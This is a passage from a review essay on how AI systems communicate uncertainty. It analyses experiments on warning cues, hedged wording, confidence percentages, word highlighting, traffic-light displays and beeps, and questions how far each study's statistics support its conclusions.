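|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 28 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Visual | 18 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Audio | 22 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Verbal | 29 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Human-like | 19 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

In good weather, before any cues, the five groups used Manual about equally often (p = 0.76). In the storm, the verbal group used it for 63% of inspections, significantly more than the no-cue group's 22% (adjusted p < 0.01). The verbal group also inspected manually more often than the human-like group (adjusted p = 0.04). No other two groups differed significantly in the storm, so the experiment didn't show that the verbal cue changes behaviour more than the visual or audio cue does.

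Okamura and Yamada also compared each group's manual rate in good weather with its rate in the storm. The rate rose significantly in all four cue groups but not in the no-cue group (p = 0.28). This doesn't establish that all four cues worked, because a rise can be significant in one group and not in another without the two groups differing significantly. The human-like group's rate rose by 17 percentage points and the no-cue group's by 7, and a gap of 10 points between groups of 19 and 28 people could easily arise by chance. The size of the rise did differ significantly among the five groups (p < 0.01), but this result doesn't identify which groups differed, and the verbal group's rise of 46 points may account for most of the difference.

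The same slip affects the article's discussion of the audio cue. Okamura and Yamada note that the audio group's manual rate was not significantly higher than the no-cue group's, and look for reasons. But the same was true of the triangle and the cartoon drone, and the audio group had the second-highest manual rate of the five groups.

The evidence that the verbal cue beat the human-like one is also weaker than it looks. The published test statistic ($t = 2.74$ with 111 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p of about 0.007 before correction. Five groups make ten pairs to compare, so a low p-value will sometimes turn up by chance. The Holm–Bonferroni method, the article's stated correction, multiplies the second-smallest of ten p-values by nine, which gives about 0.065. The published 0.04 fits a multiplier of six, which a somewhat more lenient related method allows. Whether the verbal cue beat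 the cartoon drone by the usual 0.05 standard thus depends on which correction is used. The verbal cue's lead over the triangle was not significant, although the triangle group had the same manual rate as the cartoon group to two decimal places.

The verbal group had a higher team $d'$ than the no-cue group (adjusted p = 0.04). The difference was 0.75 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), usually considered a medium to large effect. Okamura and Yamada report no significant advantage in $d'$ for the verbal cue over any other cue, or for any other cue over no cue. Accuracy didn't differ significantly among the five groups (p = 0.18).

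At the ninth checkpoint, the first for which the article lists cues, 14 of the 18 people in the visual group triggered one, compared with 14 of the 29 in the verbal group. A cue appeared only after the click that caused it, so these shares reflect choices people made after seeing at most one cue. The visual group may have relied on the drone more from the start, and this difference between the people in the two groups may explain part of the gap between the triangle and the verbal cue. The difference could also be due to chance. Okamura and Yamada published their complete data, so other researchers can check.

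The verbal cue's comparison with the audio and human-like cues is cleaner. At the ninth checkpoint, 55% of the audio group and 53% of the human-like group triggered a cue, close to the verbal group's 48%. By the fifteenth, the shares were 50% for audio, 63% for human-like and 7% for verbal. The 7% was probably low by chance, since the verbal group had been at 38% one checkpoint earlier. Even without it, the share fell in the verbal group but not in the human-like group, where people kept pressing Auto after repeatedly seeing the unhappy drone and the share reached 74% at the fourteenth checkpoint.

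### Where the accuracy gain came from

The verbal group was right 72% of the time in the storm and the no-cue group 60%. One could read this as people learning to notice when the drone was wrong. The numbers don't require that. In the storm, a manual inspection was right 86% of the time and an automatic one 50%, so a group with manual rate $m$ should score about

$$0.86\,m + 0.50\,(1 - m) = 0.50 + 0.36\,m$$

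For the verbal group, this gives $0.50 + 0.36 \times 0.63 = 0.73$, and for the no-cue group $0.50 + 0.36 \times 0.22 = 0.58$.

A similar calculation predicts team $d'$. If people inspecting manually were equally accurate on roads with and without potholes, they would report 86% of real potholes and raise a false alarm on 14% of roads without potholes. The drone's $d'$ of 0.1 in the storm corresponds to a hit rate of about 52% and a false-alarm rate of about 48%. Averaging the human and drone rates, weighted by how often each group inspected manually, gives the team's hit and false-alarm rates, from which $d'$ can be calculated.

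| Group | Accuracy, predicted | Accuracy, observed | Team $d'$, predicted | Team $d'$, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Visual | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Audio | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Verbal | 0.73 | 0.72 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| Human-like | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

The manual rate alone predicts accuracy to within two percentage points in every group. It also puts the groups in almost the right order on $d'$, although each observed value is only about 70 to 80% of the predicted one. Some shortfall is unsurprising because each person's score comes from only six decisions, and the log-linear correction for perfect scores pulls $d'$ towards zero in such small samples. Okamura and Yamada don't name the correction they used.

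The cues therefore improved results by changing how often people did the job themselves. The higher team $d'$ is not evidence that participants got better at spotting the drone's individual errors, because they chose whether to do the job themselves before they saw its verdict.

This also makes the non-significant result for accuracy less discouraging. Moving work from an inspector who is right half the time to one who is right 86% of the time must raise accuracy on average. But with only six checkpoints per person, chance strongly affects each person's score. Someone with a 60% chance of being right at each checkpoint will get two or fewer right nearly one time in five, and five or six right nearly one time in four.

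The verbal group scored 72%, the highest of the four cue groups, compared with 60% for the group with no cue. That closed a little under half of the gap between the no-cue group and consistent manual inspection, which would have scored about 86%. Always reporting "no pothole" would have scored higher than the no-cue group and only a little lower than the verbal group.

The experiment also couldn't show whether the cues did any harm. They appeared only in the storm, when Manual was always the better choice, so the program never warned anyone needlessly. The weather also never cleared again, so the experiment couldn't show whether warned participants would go back to the drone once they could trust it again. Okamura brought the good weather back in two later experiments that used only verbal cues.

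### The indicator that was always on

Participants in the no-cue group heard the thunder, saw the screen darken and could read on the indicator that the drone had become unreliable, but they still left 78% of the storm inspections to it. Okamura and Yamada interpret this as a failure of continuous display, which surprised them because earlier research had recommended that method.

Okamura and Yamada explain this with a model from work on automated cars, in which a person perceives, understands, predicts and then adapts. On this account, people saw the indicator drop but didn't work out what the drop meant for the next inspection, and a cue that came right after a click made the connection easier. The researchers add that the no-cue group might have adapted on a longer flight. In one of Okamura's follow-ups, an uncued group did appear to learn over a longer flight.

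Fukuchi and Yamada cite the result as evidence that people pay less attention to information that is always on display. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't record where participants looked, so they may have missed the indicator, or seen it and not known what to do with it. To use it properly, they had to compare the drone's reliability with their own, and their only guide to their own was the instructions' mention of a 75% average.

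They may also have understood the indicator and wanted to finish in time. Okamura and Yamada expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds, a manual one 15 seconds and the flight to the next checkpoint 10 seconds. On those estimates, the most accurate strategy, using Auto at the six good-weather checkpoints and Manual at the other 16, would take 520 seconds, but the limit was 510. Participants who wanted to reach the stated goal of 22 checkpoints therefore had a reason to use Auto at some of those 16, however reliable they thought the drone was.

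Okamura and Yamada reply that time can't have mattered much, because participants who saw cues quickly switched to manual inspection even though it took longer. This shows that a cue can outweigh time pressure, but not that people without a cue felt no time pressure. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a survey of 96 studies, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) give the same warning about behavioural measures in general, that people may rely on automation simply to reduce their workload.

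The framework can account for such motives. Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying $P_{man}$, the user's chance of doing the task correctly alone, by a number $\gamma$, which is below 1 for a person who would rather not do the task by hand. With manual accuracy at 0.86 and the drone's at 0.50, choosing Auto in the storm is reasonable, not over-trusting, if $\gamma$ is below about 0.58. They did not use $\gamma$ in the experiment, so the program did not distinguish participants who were in a hurry from those who trusted the drone too much.

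Whatever the reason for the low manual rate, the experiment can't establish that the indicator was useless, because all five groups had one. It compared an indicator alone with an indicator plus a cue, so the manual rate without either is unknown. No group saw the balloon or the triangle on permanent display, either. The verbal cue might have beaten the indicator alone because it came at the right moment, because of its content, or because it was an extra signal.

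Displays that update have helped in other studies. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* describes McGuirl and Sarter's study of pilots, who made more accurate decisions about ice on the aircraft when they saw continually updated confidence values than when they saw a single overall reliability figure. Wischnewski and colleagues found that confidence and uncertainty displays generally helped, though they sometimes added to workload. The drone result suggests that an indicator in the corner of the screen was not enough to influence untrained people within a few minutes, while they were also steering and watching the clock.

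### How far to trust the ranking

Of the 194 people who joined the experiment, 78 strayed so far from the route that they ran out of time, and Okamura and Yamada excluded them from the analysis. Losing 40% of the participants after random assignment can leave the groups no longer comparable. The article gives the group sizes only after the exclusions. If the five groups began with about 39 people each, the verbal group would have lost a quarter of its members and the visual group more than half. But the original groups may have been less even, and chance alone could then explain the final sizes.

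Participants who lost their way before the ninth checkpoint had probably not yet seen a cue, so a cue is unlikely to have caused their loss from the study. However, the article doesn't say when they got lost. Those who remained could handle the simulator, and people who struggle with the controls may need a warning most.

The remaining groups had between 18 and 29 members each, a small number for comparing cues. Even the difference in manual rate between the verbal group (0.63) and the audio group (0.42) was not statistically significant, so words could be much better than a tone or only slightly better.

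The audio cue played only once, over the noise of the thunderstorm and the drone's engine, and Okamura and Yamada suspect that this weakened it. Participants had set their volume beforehand with a plain 400-hertz beep. Anyone who missed the tone could not hear it again until the next click on Auto, whereas the other cues stayed on the screen for two seconds. The storm may also have made the red warning triangle less effective, since participants could easily have taken it as a warning about the weather.

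Okamura and Yamada suggest that the verbal cue succeeded because of what it said, more than because it used words. They are confident that people noticed the triangle and the cartoon drone, and conclude that being conspicuous wasn't enough. Only the verbal cue mentioned the "choice", while the others amounted to a general caution. Reading that word may have helped people get from noticing a problem to doing something about it. The researchers tentatively recommend that a cue be reasonably noticeable in its surroundings and that its meaning lead the user towards the possible next actions.

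The explanation fits the data, but the experiment didn't test it, because the cues differed in message as well as in medium. A balloon that read only "Caution" would have helped to separate the two. The study also used only one sentence, one triangle, one tone and one cartoon face, and a different sentence or a better face might have changed the order.

The task also made the sentence unusually easy to act on. Participants had only two buttons and had just pressed one, so the balloon's remark that this might not be a good idea pointed to the other, manual inspection, without naming it. The same words beneath a chatbot's answer would leave the reader to work out what to do instead. Even with the same drone, Okamura found the verbal cue's effect milder when people were piloting continuously, perhaps because they had to read while they steered.

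Later work has sometimes dropped these qualifications. In *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021) write that verbal cues are more effective than audible and visual ones, citing a follow-up paper by Okamura and Yamada. The four-cue experiment supports only the narrower claim that a short sentence about the user's choice, shown just after that choice, got people to take over from a failing AI far more often than no cue did, and probably more often than an unhappy cartoon drone. The verbal cue had the highest average on every measure in the storm, but its lead over the triangle and the tone could be due to chance.

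## Cues on the screen: words, numbers and colour

The drone in Okamura and Yamada's experiment could report only "pothole" or "no pothole", so every warning had to appear elsewhere on the screen. A chatbot answers in sentences, so its designers can put the doubt inside the answer as a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but". They can also show it beside the answer as a percentage, a bar or a traffic light, or mark the doubtful words in colour. In most experiments, these cues differed in message as well as form.

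### Hedges inside the answer

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first large experiments on hedges, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory. Participants could use any resource, including the web. Most also saw answers from a fictional search engine, built from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

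One group saw plain AI answers. A second group saw the same answers, but half of them opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third group, half the answers opened with a general hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer was identical, so the two kinds of hedge nominally gave the same information. A fourth group had no AI.

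| | Plain answers | First person | General wording | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Final answer correct | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

The first-person group differed significantly from the plain group on all four measures, while the general-wording group didn't differ significantly on any. Kim and colleagues conclude that the perspective of a hedge matters. But the two hedged groups differed significantly from each other only in their willingness to use the AI, so the experiment doesn't show that "I'm not sure" prevents more errors than "It's not clear". General wording even had the larger effect when hedged answers were compared with unhedged ones within each group. It cut agreement from 85% to 71%, a significant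 drop, while first-person wording cut it from 80% to 73%, which could be chance.

Kim and colleagues also reported results separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. The last two columns below show $d'$ and $c$ calculated from their averages.

| Group and type of answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (same answer reached alone) | 78% | 35% | 1.15 | −0.20 |
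| Plain answers | 89% | 67% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First person, unhedged | 92% | 56% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First person, hedged | 89% | 48% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| General wording, unhedged | 95% | 67% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| General wording, hedged | 83% | 52% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

Hedges lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers. First-person hedges lowered it by 3 points for right answers and 8 points for wrong ones. With general wording, the two drops were nearly equal, at 12 and 15 points. In the first-person group, $d'$ was almost the same for hedged and unhedged answers (1.29 and 1.26), but in the general-wording group it was lower for hedged answers (0.91 against 1.18).

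This is expected, because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random. A hedge was as likely to appear in a right answer as in a wrong one, so people couldn't use it to tell the two apart. It could only make them more careful, and the first-person group did report searching the web more often after a hedged answer (34% of the time) than after an unhedged one (23%). Searching worked well on these questions. People without AI searched 93% of the time and scored highest.

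The first-person group also did better than the plain group on unhedged answers, where its $d'$ was 1.26. Seeing the AI admit doubt on some questions may have made people more careful on the rest. The difference between the groups may also be due to chance, since each person saw only two answers in each cell of the table and the researchers excluded 38% of the original responses for poor quality.

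A badly placed hedge does more harm as the AI improves. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right nine times out of ten, putting a general hedge on a hundred answers at random would lose about ten right answers and fix one or two wrong ones. The first-person hedge would lose about three and fix one.

When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of participants who saw the first-person wording blamed the AI's own limits, compared with 7% of those who saw the general wording. Participants who saw the general wording, "It's not clear", more often thought that the question was hard or that the evidence conflicted. People who blame the AI have a good reason to look elsewhere, but those who blame the question may expect to find nothing better. A few participants thought the hedges were there to protect the company from liability.

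### Hedging the answers that are wrong

A hedge would be more useful if it appeared mostly when the AI was wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, using a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI that cannot see the finished pattern picks one of 24 similar pieces and places it. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges and judged whether the AI had chosen the right piece.

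When people saw only the AI's original message, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell right placements from wrong ones. The messages were often vague, and some just repeated the person's own description. In another version, the researchers added a precise description of the piece, plus a hedge on turns where they knew the AI was wrong. People then accepted only 36% of wrong placements but still accepted 74% of right ones, a $d'$ of about 1.0.

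A person who asked for a pink spiral and reads that the AI placed a blue one can catch the mistake without any hedge. Poelitz and colleagues found that a precise description of what the AI had done helped, and that adding hedges helped more. They collected only judgments, since participants' choices had no effect on the recorded game.

Real systems cannot identify exactly which of their answers are wrong, so Poelitz and colleagues also tried hedges based on the model's own uncertainty. They asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one and put hedges where its probabilities were most spread out. This signal was weak, ranking a wrong placement as more uncertain than a right one only about 55% of the time. People deferred to these hedges without making better decisions, and the researchers conclude that hedges of this kind can do more harm than good.

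By default, models hedge little. In the same puzzle, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns and GPT-5 on 16.7%, even though vague instructions led to errors up to 77% of the time. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models communicate risk, describes a 2023 test in which models explaining their reasoning reported an average confidence of 94%, whatever the quality of the explanation. A designer who wants useful hedges therefore has to estimate the model's reliability separately and put that estimate into words.

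The words can also give a reason for the AI's uncertainty, and the reason affects how much people rely on the AI. Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, asked 240 people to predict health insurance costs with an AI's help. Some learned that the uncertainty came from randomness in the data, and others that it came from gaps in the model's knowledge. Both messages reduced reliance on the AI compared with showing no uncertainty, but the message about randomness reduced it more.

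That is arguably the wrong way round. If costs are inherently unpredictable, a person's guess is subject to the same randomness, so there is little reason to prefer it. A gap in the model's information is a better reason to step in, because the person may be able to fill it. People may take "random" as a stronger warning than it is.

A longer explanation doesn't necessarily help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 200 people saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. The three groups reported nearly identical average confidence in their decisions (5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7) and nearly identical reliance on the AI. Participants were less confident when the AI's stated certainty was low, so they evidently noticed how sure it was.

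### What "likely" and "85%" mean to readers

A well-placed hedge can still fail if readers interpret it differently. In research reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), speakers and listeners used "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common.

*"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several studies into a list of average meanings, in which "very likely" stands for about 85%, "quite likely" for 72%, "rather likely" for 69%, "fairly likely" for 66%, "somewhat likely" for 59% and "not likely" for 21%. The order is sensible, but the steps between neighbouring phrases are much smaller than the disagreement between readers. In one of the studies behind the list, the middle half of the answers for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. If a chatbot used "rather likely" for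 69% and "fairly likely" for 66%, readers wouldn't pick up the difference.

Researchers can still use the averages to make a model's wording more consistent. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) sorts a model's confidence into bins, gives each bin hedges that people on average read as that probability, and then weaves the hedge into a sentence or adds it at the end. However, individual readers still interpret the same hedge differently, and there is no agreed probability for "I'm not sure, but", the phrase that Kim and colleagues tested.

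A confidence percentage alone doesn't make clear what it is a percentage of. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight regular chatbot users about confidence scores. Some took the score as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between interpretations during a single interview.

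These readings lead to different behaviour. Someone who thinks 85% is the chance that a medicine dose is right has a good reason to look it up, but someone who thinks the AI has done the checking will stop there. Most of the eight still preferred percentages to "high" or "low" because numbers seemed more exact, particularly for health questions. Eight people, three of them under 18, can show that such misreadings exist but not how common they are.

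### Colour on individual words

A long answer can be mostly right but wrong in one detail, and a single score for the whole answer can't show which one. Highlighting is meant to show where the error might be by colouring the words the model was least sure of.

The usual method uses the probability that a language model gives each possible next word, or fragment of a word, as it writes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) coloured text strong red where the chosen word or fragment had a probability below about 37%, and pink where it was below about 61%. These probabilities measure uncertainty about the wording, which is not the same as uncertainty about the facts. When a model could write either "usually" or "typically", it gives each a low probability, although the choice doesn't matter. If it has thoroughly learned a wrong dose, it will give that dose a high probability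 and the number will stay uncoloured.

Bo and colleagues compared highlighting with a fixed sentence at the end of every answer. The sentence reminded people to verify the information because the assistant might not know their situation. The 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the US law school entrance test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. A comparison group saw the advice with no cue, and another group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

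The red words gave some information about each answer, while the sentence was the same every time and could not distinguish good advice from bad. The sentence still did better on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues divided the rate at which people switched to good advice by the rate at which they switched to bad advice, and only the sentence raised this ratio significantly. With highlighting, people resisted bad advice more but also seemed to follow good advice less. Highlighting also made people think worse of the advice.

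The advantage was narrow. No cue improved the ratio on the jars, and no cue significantly improved people's final answers on either task. Each person saw only two questions of each kind. The sentence may have worked because it prompted people to reread a puzzle they could solve from its text. They had no comparable way to check an answer about a jar of 856 jellybeans.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared highlighting with other levels of detail. They had 192 people answer eight medical questions of the kind Kim and colleagues had used, again with four right and four wrong AI answers. One group saw no uncertainty cue. Another saw a red bar for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram of the answer's reasoning steps with a score for each. The last group saw the answer with individual words shaded, and could point at a word to see its score or hide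 all but the most doubtful ones.

Everyone saw the same answer text, but the uncertainty scores differed between displays. For the bar and the diagram, the model rated its own uncertainty, while the shading was based on word probabilities. Villavicencio and colleagues checked that the displays didn't openly contradict each other, and argue that using one method for all three would have been artificial. That is a fair defence for a study of current interfaces, but it means that the level of detail and the source of the scores changed together.

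| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 83% | 52% | 0.90 | −0.49 |
| Bar for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| Diagram of reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 0.87 | −0.48 |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 1.02 | −0.69 |

Shading made people agree with the AI significantly more often, 73% of the time against 67% with no cue. They agreed more with both right and wrong answers, so the calculated $c$ moved further towards acceptance while $d'$ barely changed. The bar and the diagram did not change agreement, though they made people less confident in their own answers. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

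It is surprising that an uncertainty cue can make people accept more. One possible explanation is that a few red words make the rest of an answer look as though someone has vouched for it. Bo's participants, by contrast, seemed to rely on the advice less when they saw red words. They had already chosen an answer and could treat the colour as a reason to keep it, whereas the medical participants mostly had no answer of their own.

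People who saw the diagram clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches than people with no cue. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that it let people judge reliability without leaving the page. But this group was no more accurate, and the model's ratings of itself were a poor substitute for a source. The researchers had balanced the questions for correctness and amount of uncertainty, so the displays probably did little to help people spot wrong answers.

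### Bars, arrows and traffic lights

Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel (2025), in *Trusting AI*, studied purely graphical cues by showing 147 people still scenes from three simple games. In Pac-Man, an arrow marked the path a ghost would probably take. In a penalty shoot-out, shades of green marked good places to aim. In Minesweeper, colour marked squares as safe or dangerous. Participants chose a move after seeing a plain prediction, then chose again after seeing the same scene with the uncertainty drawn in. Thicker arrows, stronger green or more solid colour meant higher probability.

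A third of the participants changed their move in more than half of the scenes. Changes were most common with shades of green (56%), then arrow thickness (24%) and transparency (11%). However, each cue appeared in only one game, so the differences may come from the games rather than the cues. Moving a penalty kick to a brighter spot is easy, while a Pac-Man surrounded by ghosts may have only one way out. The version showing uncertainty also contained more information than the plain one, such as up to four possible paths for a ghost instead of one. It always came second, so some people may have changed their move just because they were looking at the scene again.

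Reyes and colleagues measured trust on a ten-point scale. Trust rose for 48% of participants and fell for 52%. Among the 43 people with a negative attitude to AI, it rose for 58%, and their average gain (0.39 points) was significantly larger than that of people who liked AI (0.05). The researchers see this as a benefit, but they didn't measure whether participants' trust was deserved. People designed the scenes and presented them as an AI's work, and nobody scored the moves as good or bad.

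Arrow thickness reportedly raised both trust and confidence more than transparency did, but the evidence is shaky. The printed test results for trust and confidence are identical to the third decimal place, so at least one set is presumably a copying error. The printed statistic also corresponds to a p-value of about 0.013, not below 0.001 as stated.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared a number with a picture as a cue to an AI's uncertainty. Its 104 participants played customer service agents for a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters and matched ten emails to eight ready-made replies. An AI ranked the replies, and participants knew that it put the correct one first 80% of the time. One group saw a score beside each reply, such as 0.50, and the other saw a green, yellow or red traffic light.

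Overall the two groups did about equally well, with 92% correct for numbers and 91% for lights. The workload they reported didn't differ significantly either. The interesting cases are the two emails on which the AI ranked a wrong reply first and the correct one second:

| AI's scores (wrong reply, correct reply) | Traffic lights | Correct with lights | Correct with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.24 | Yellow, red | 84% | 96% |
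| 0.57, 0.43 | Yellow, yellow | 88% | 66% |

Converting scores to colours lost information, and the effect depended on where the cut-offs fell. In the email with scores of 0.50 and 0.24, the correct reply got a red light, which probably put people off it. In the other email, both replies got yellow, so people had to read the replies to choose between them. The numerical scores still differed, and a third of the group shown them chose the wrong reply because it scored higher.

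Markus and colleagues used one email of each type, and they acknowledge that the difficulty of the emails could explain the same pattern. They also can't explain a difference they found on an email where the AI was right (80% with lights, 96% with numbers). Their smallest p-value, 0.007, is slightly above the threshold that a strict correction for nine comparisons would set. No group worked without a cue, so the study can't show that either format helped.

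### The same doubt in four formats

After their interviews, Warren and colleagues ran the largest comparison of formats so far, an online experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. The wrong answer to the drug question gave a dose five times too high.

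Some people saw the answer alone. Others saw one of five additions:

- a small label under the answer reading high or low confidence
- the same message in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of the sources
- source icons with a sentence in the answer, such as "Plant experts agree" or a remark that few sources gave the same instructions

The label and the bubble showed the same information in different places. The percentage was more precise but took only two values, so it also amounted to "high" or "low". The sentence came with source icons, and the version expressing uncertainty about plants and physics included advice to double-check. The formats were therefore not perfectly matched, but they were closer than in most of the other studies.

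Before learning whether the answer was correct, people rated its accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 if they saw a high-confidence cue and 3.62 if they saw a low-confidence cue. This gap did not differ significantly between the label, the bubble, the percentage and the sentence. With about 4,100 people in this analysis, a large advantage for any one format would probably have shown up. Ratings of right and wrong answers also differed by 0.15 points, so the cue affected ratings about as much as correctness did, even though the cue was unrelated to correctness.

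Other ratings varied slightly with the format, by at most about 0.2 standard deviations. People trusted the chatbot least when they saw a percentage, and significantly less than when they saw the label or the source icons. Trust with the label or the icons did not differ significantly from trust with no addition. People who saw sources with a sentence gave the highest ratings for having enough information to judge the answer, significantly higher than people who saw the bubble.

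Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was correct and asked about trust again, and the effect of format disappeared. Whether the answer was correct now made a difference of 1.9 standard deviations, roughly ten times the largest effect of format. This is limited evidence against cues, because people who already know an answer is wrong don't need a warning about it. In practice, it matters more whether they would treat the chatbot's next answer differently, but no participant saw another answer.

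After a mistake, trust fell further if the cue had signalled high confidence than if it had signalled low confidence. Warren and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer cautious cues, since people seem to punish confident mistakes. But the fall may be larger partly because high-confidence cues had raised trust beforehand.

The reveal does show how strongly people respond to feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. An AI's hint shifted people's answers by about 20 percentage points when they had no feedback on the AI, but by 9 when feedback had shown it to be unreliable. Everyday users rarely get such clear feedback.

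### What speaks for each format

Words in the answer are the hardest cue to skip, since people read them on the way to the content. Unlike a colour, they can also include a reason and a next step. Ana's expenses app could show "The total looks like 84.50, but the first digit is faint, so check it". The experiments support hedges mainly as a way to make people check more, and less as a measure of how much doubt there is, because readers disagree widely about what a phrase means. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the AI, which is a drawback if the system is usually right.

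Numbers suit people who must compare several options or set a rule, such as rereading every receipt below 90%. They show the difference between 0.57 and 0.43, which a traffic light may not, though people may then act on a small difference that means little. A number needs an explanation of what it measures. "Right on 50 of the last 100 faded receipts" would avoid most of the misreadings found in Warren's interviews, if the app has kept such a record.

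Colours, bars and sizes are quick to scan, so they suit someone with eighty receipts who needs to find the five worth checking. They work best when the designer can choose sensible cut-offs. For customer service agents, two yellow lights meant that they had to decide for themselves, which was the right message in one case. No study here shows that a graphic improves decisions more than the same information in words or numbers.

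Highlighting has the strongest case in principle for long answers, because it can show where the problem is. Current versions often mark uncertain wording, and in one experiment they led people to accept more wrong answers. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a fuller version that grouped and ranked doubtful passages, explained each concern and offered ways to respond. Their 18 participants checked long answers more efficiently and with less effort than with plain confidence cues. The plain cues contained much less information, so the result supports the explanations and ranking more than the colour.

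Links to sources let people check an answer, though they don't signal that it may be wrong. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Warren's survey of 1,000 American AI users suggests that people already check answers against sources. Looking things up online and reviewing the AI's sources were among their most common methods, while asking the AI how confident it was ranked among the least common.

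## Beeps, speech and tone of voice

Visual cues work only for people who are looking at the screen. Drivers and cooks are looking at something else, blind people can't see the cues, and some smart speakers have no screen. To reach these users, a designer can add a beep to the AI's spoken answer, change how the voice delivers it, or have the AI say that it is unsure. Listeners can recognise uncertainty from a sound as short as half a second, but this doesn't always help them find errors.

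### Beeps that express doubt

People convey how sure they are through timing, intonation, loudness and voice quality as well as words, according to the research reviewed in *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026). Some robot designers copy such signals with gestures and eye movements. In *Proposing Artificial Subtle Expressions as an Intuitive Notification Methodology*, Komatsu, Yamada and colleagues (2010) argued that this approach is expensive and that people tend to overestimate a machine that seems human, so its failures disappoint them. They proposed using artificial subtle expressions instead, which are simple signals, such as a short beep or a blinking light, that let people sense a machine's internal state.

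Such a signal must use a single channel and accompany a main message, without which it means nothing. People must also understand it without an explanation, and in the way the designer intended. The chime of an arriving email would not qualify, because the chime is itself the message.

In a test of this idea, 19 Japanese students played a treasure-hunting video game. In each of 20 rounds, they chose among three hills, one of which hid a coin worth 50 yen. A Lego robot beside the player suggested a hill by number in a synthetic voice, and 0.2 seconds later played a half-second tone. In ten rounds the tone stayed at 400 hertz, and in the other ten it slid down to 250, like the tone in the later drone study. Nobody mentioned the tones to the players, and the game didn't show whether the chosen hill had held the coin, so they couldn't learn what the tones meant by trial and error.

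On average, players rejected 1.73 of the ten suggestions with a flat tone and 4.58 of the ten with a falling tone. In interviews afterwards, five players said they had immediately understood the tones as a sign of confidence. The other 14 said they hadn't noticed them. Those 14 still rejected more suggestions with the falling tone than with the flat one (3.43 against 2.28, p < 0.05). Komatsu and colleagues conclude that they had interpreted the tones unconsciously.

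From the published averages, we can calculate that the five players who noticed the tones together rejected about 39 of their 50 suggestions with a falling tone and only one of their 50 with a flat tone. They treated the tone almost as an instruction, whereas it changed only about one decision in ten for everyone else. The smaller effect is barely significant, and calling it unconscious depends on players' reports that they had noticed nothing. The tones make a weak alarm because 14 of the 19 players didn't notice them.

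The game may also have hidden some of the tone's effect. A player who rejected a suggestion had to choose blindly between the other two hills, which makes sense only if the suggestion has less than one chance in three of being right. A player who took the falling tone to mean "fairly unsure" should still have followed the suggestion. Every suggestion was correct, so each rejection cost the player a coin. The experiment shows that the tone conveyed a meaning, but it can't show that the tone helps people catch errors. Because every round had a tone, it also can't rule out that the flat tone reassured players as much as the falling tone worried them.

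### Other languages and other channels

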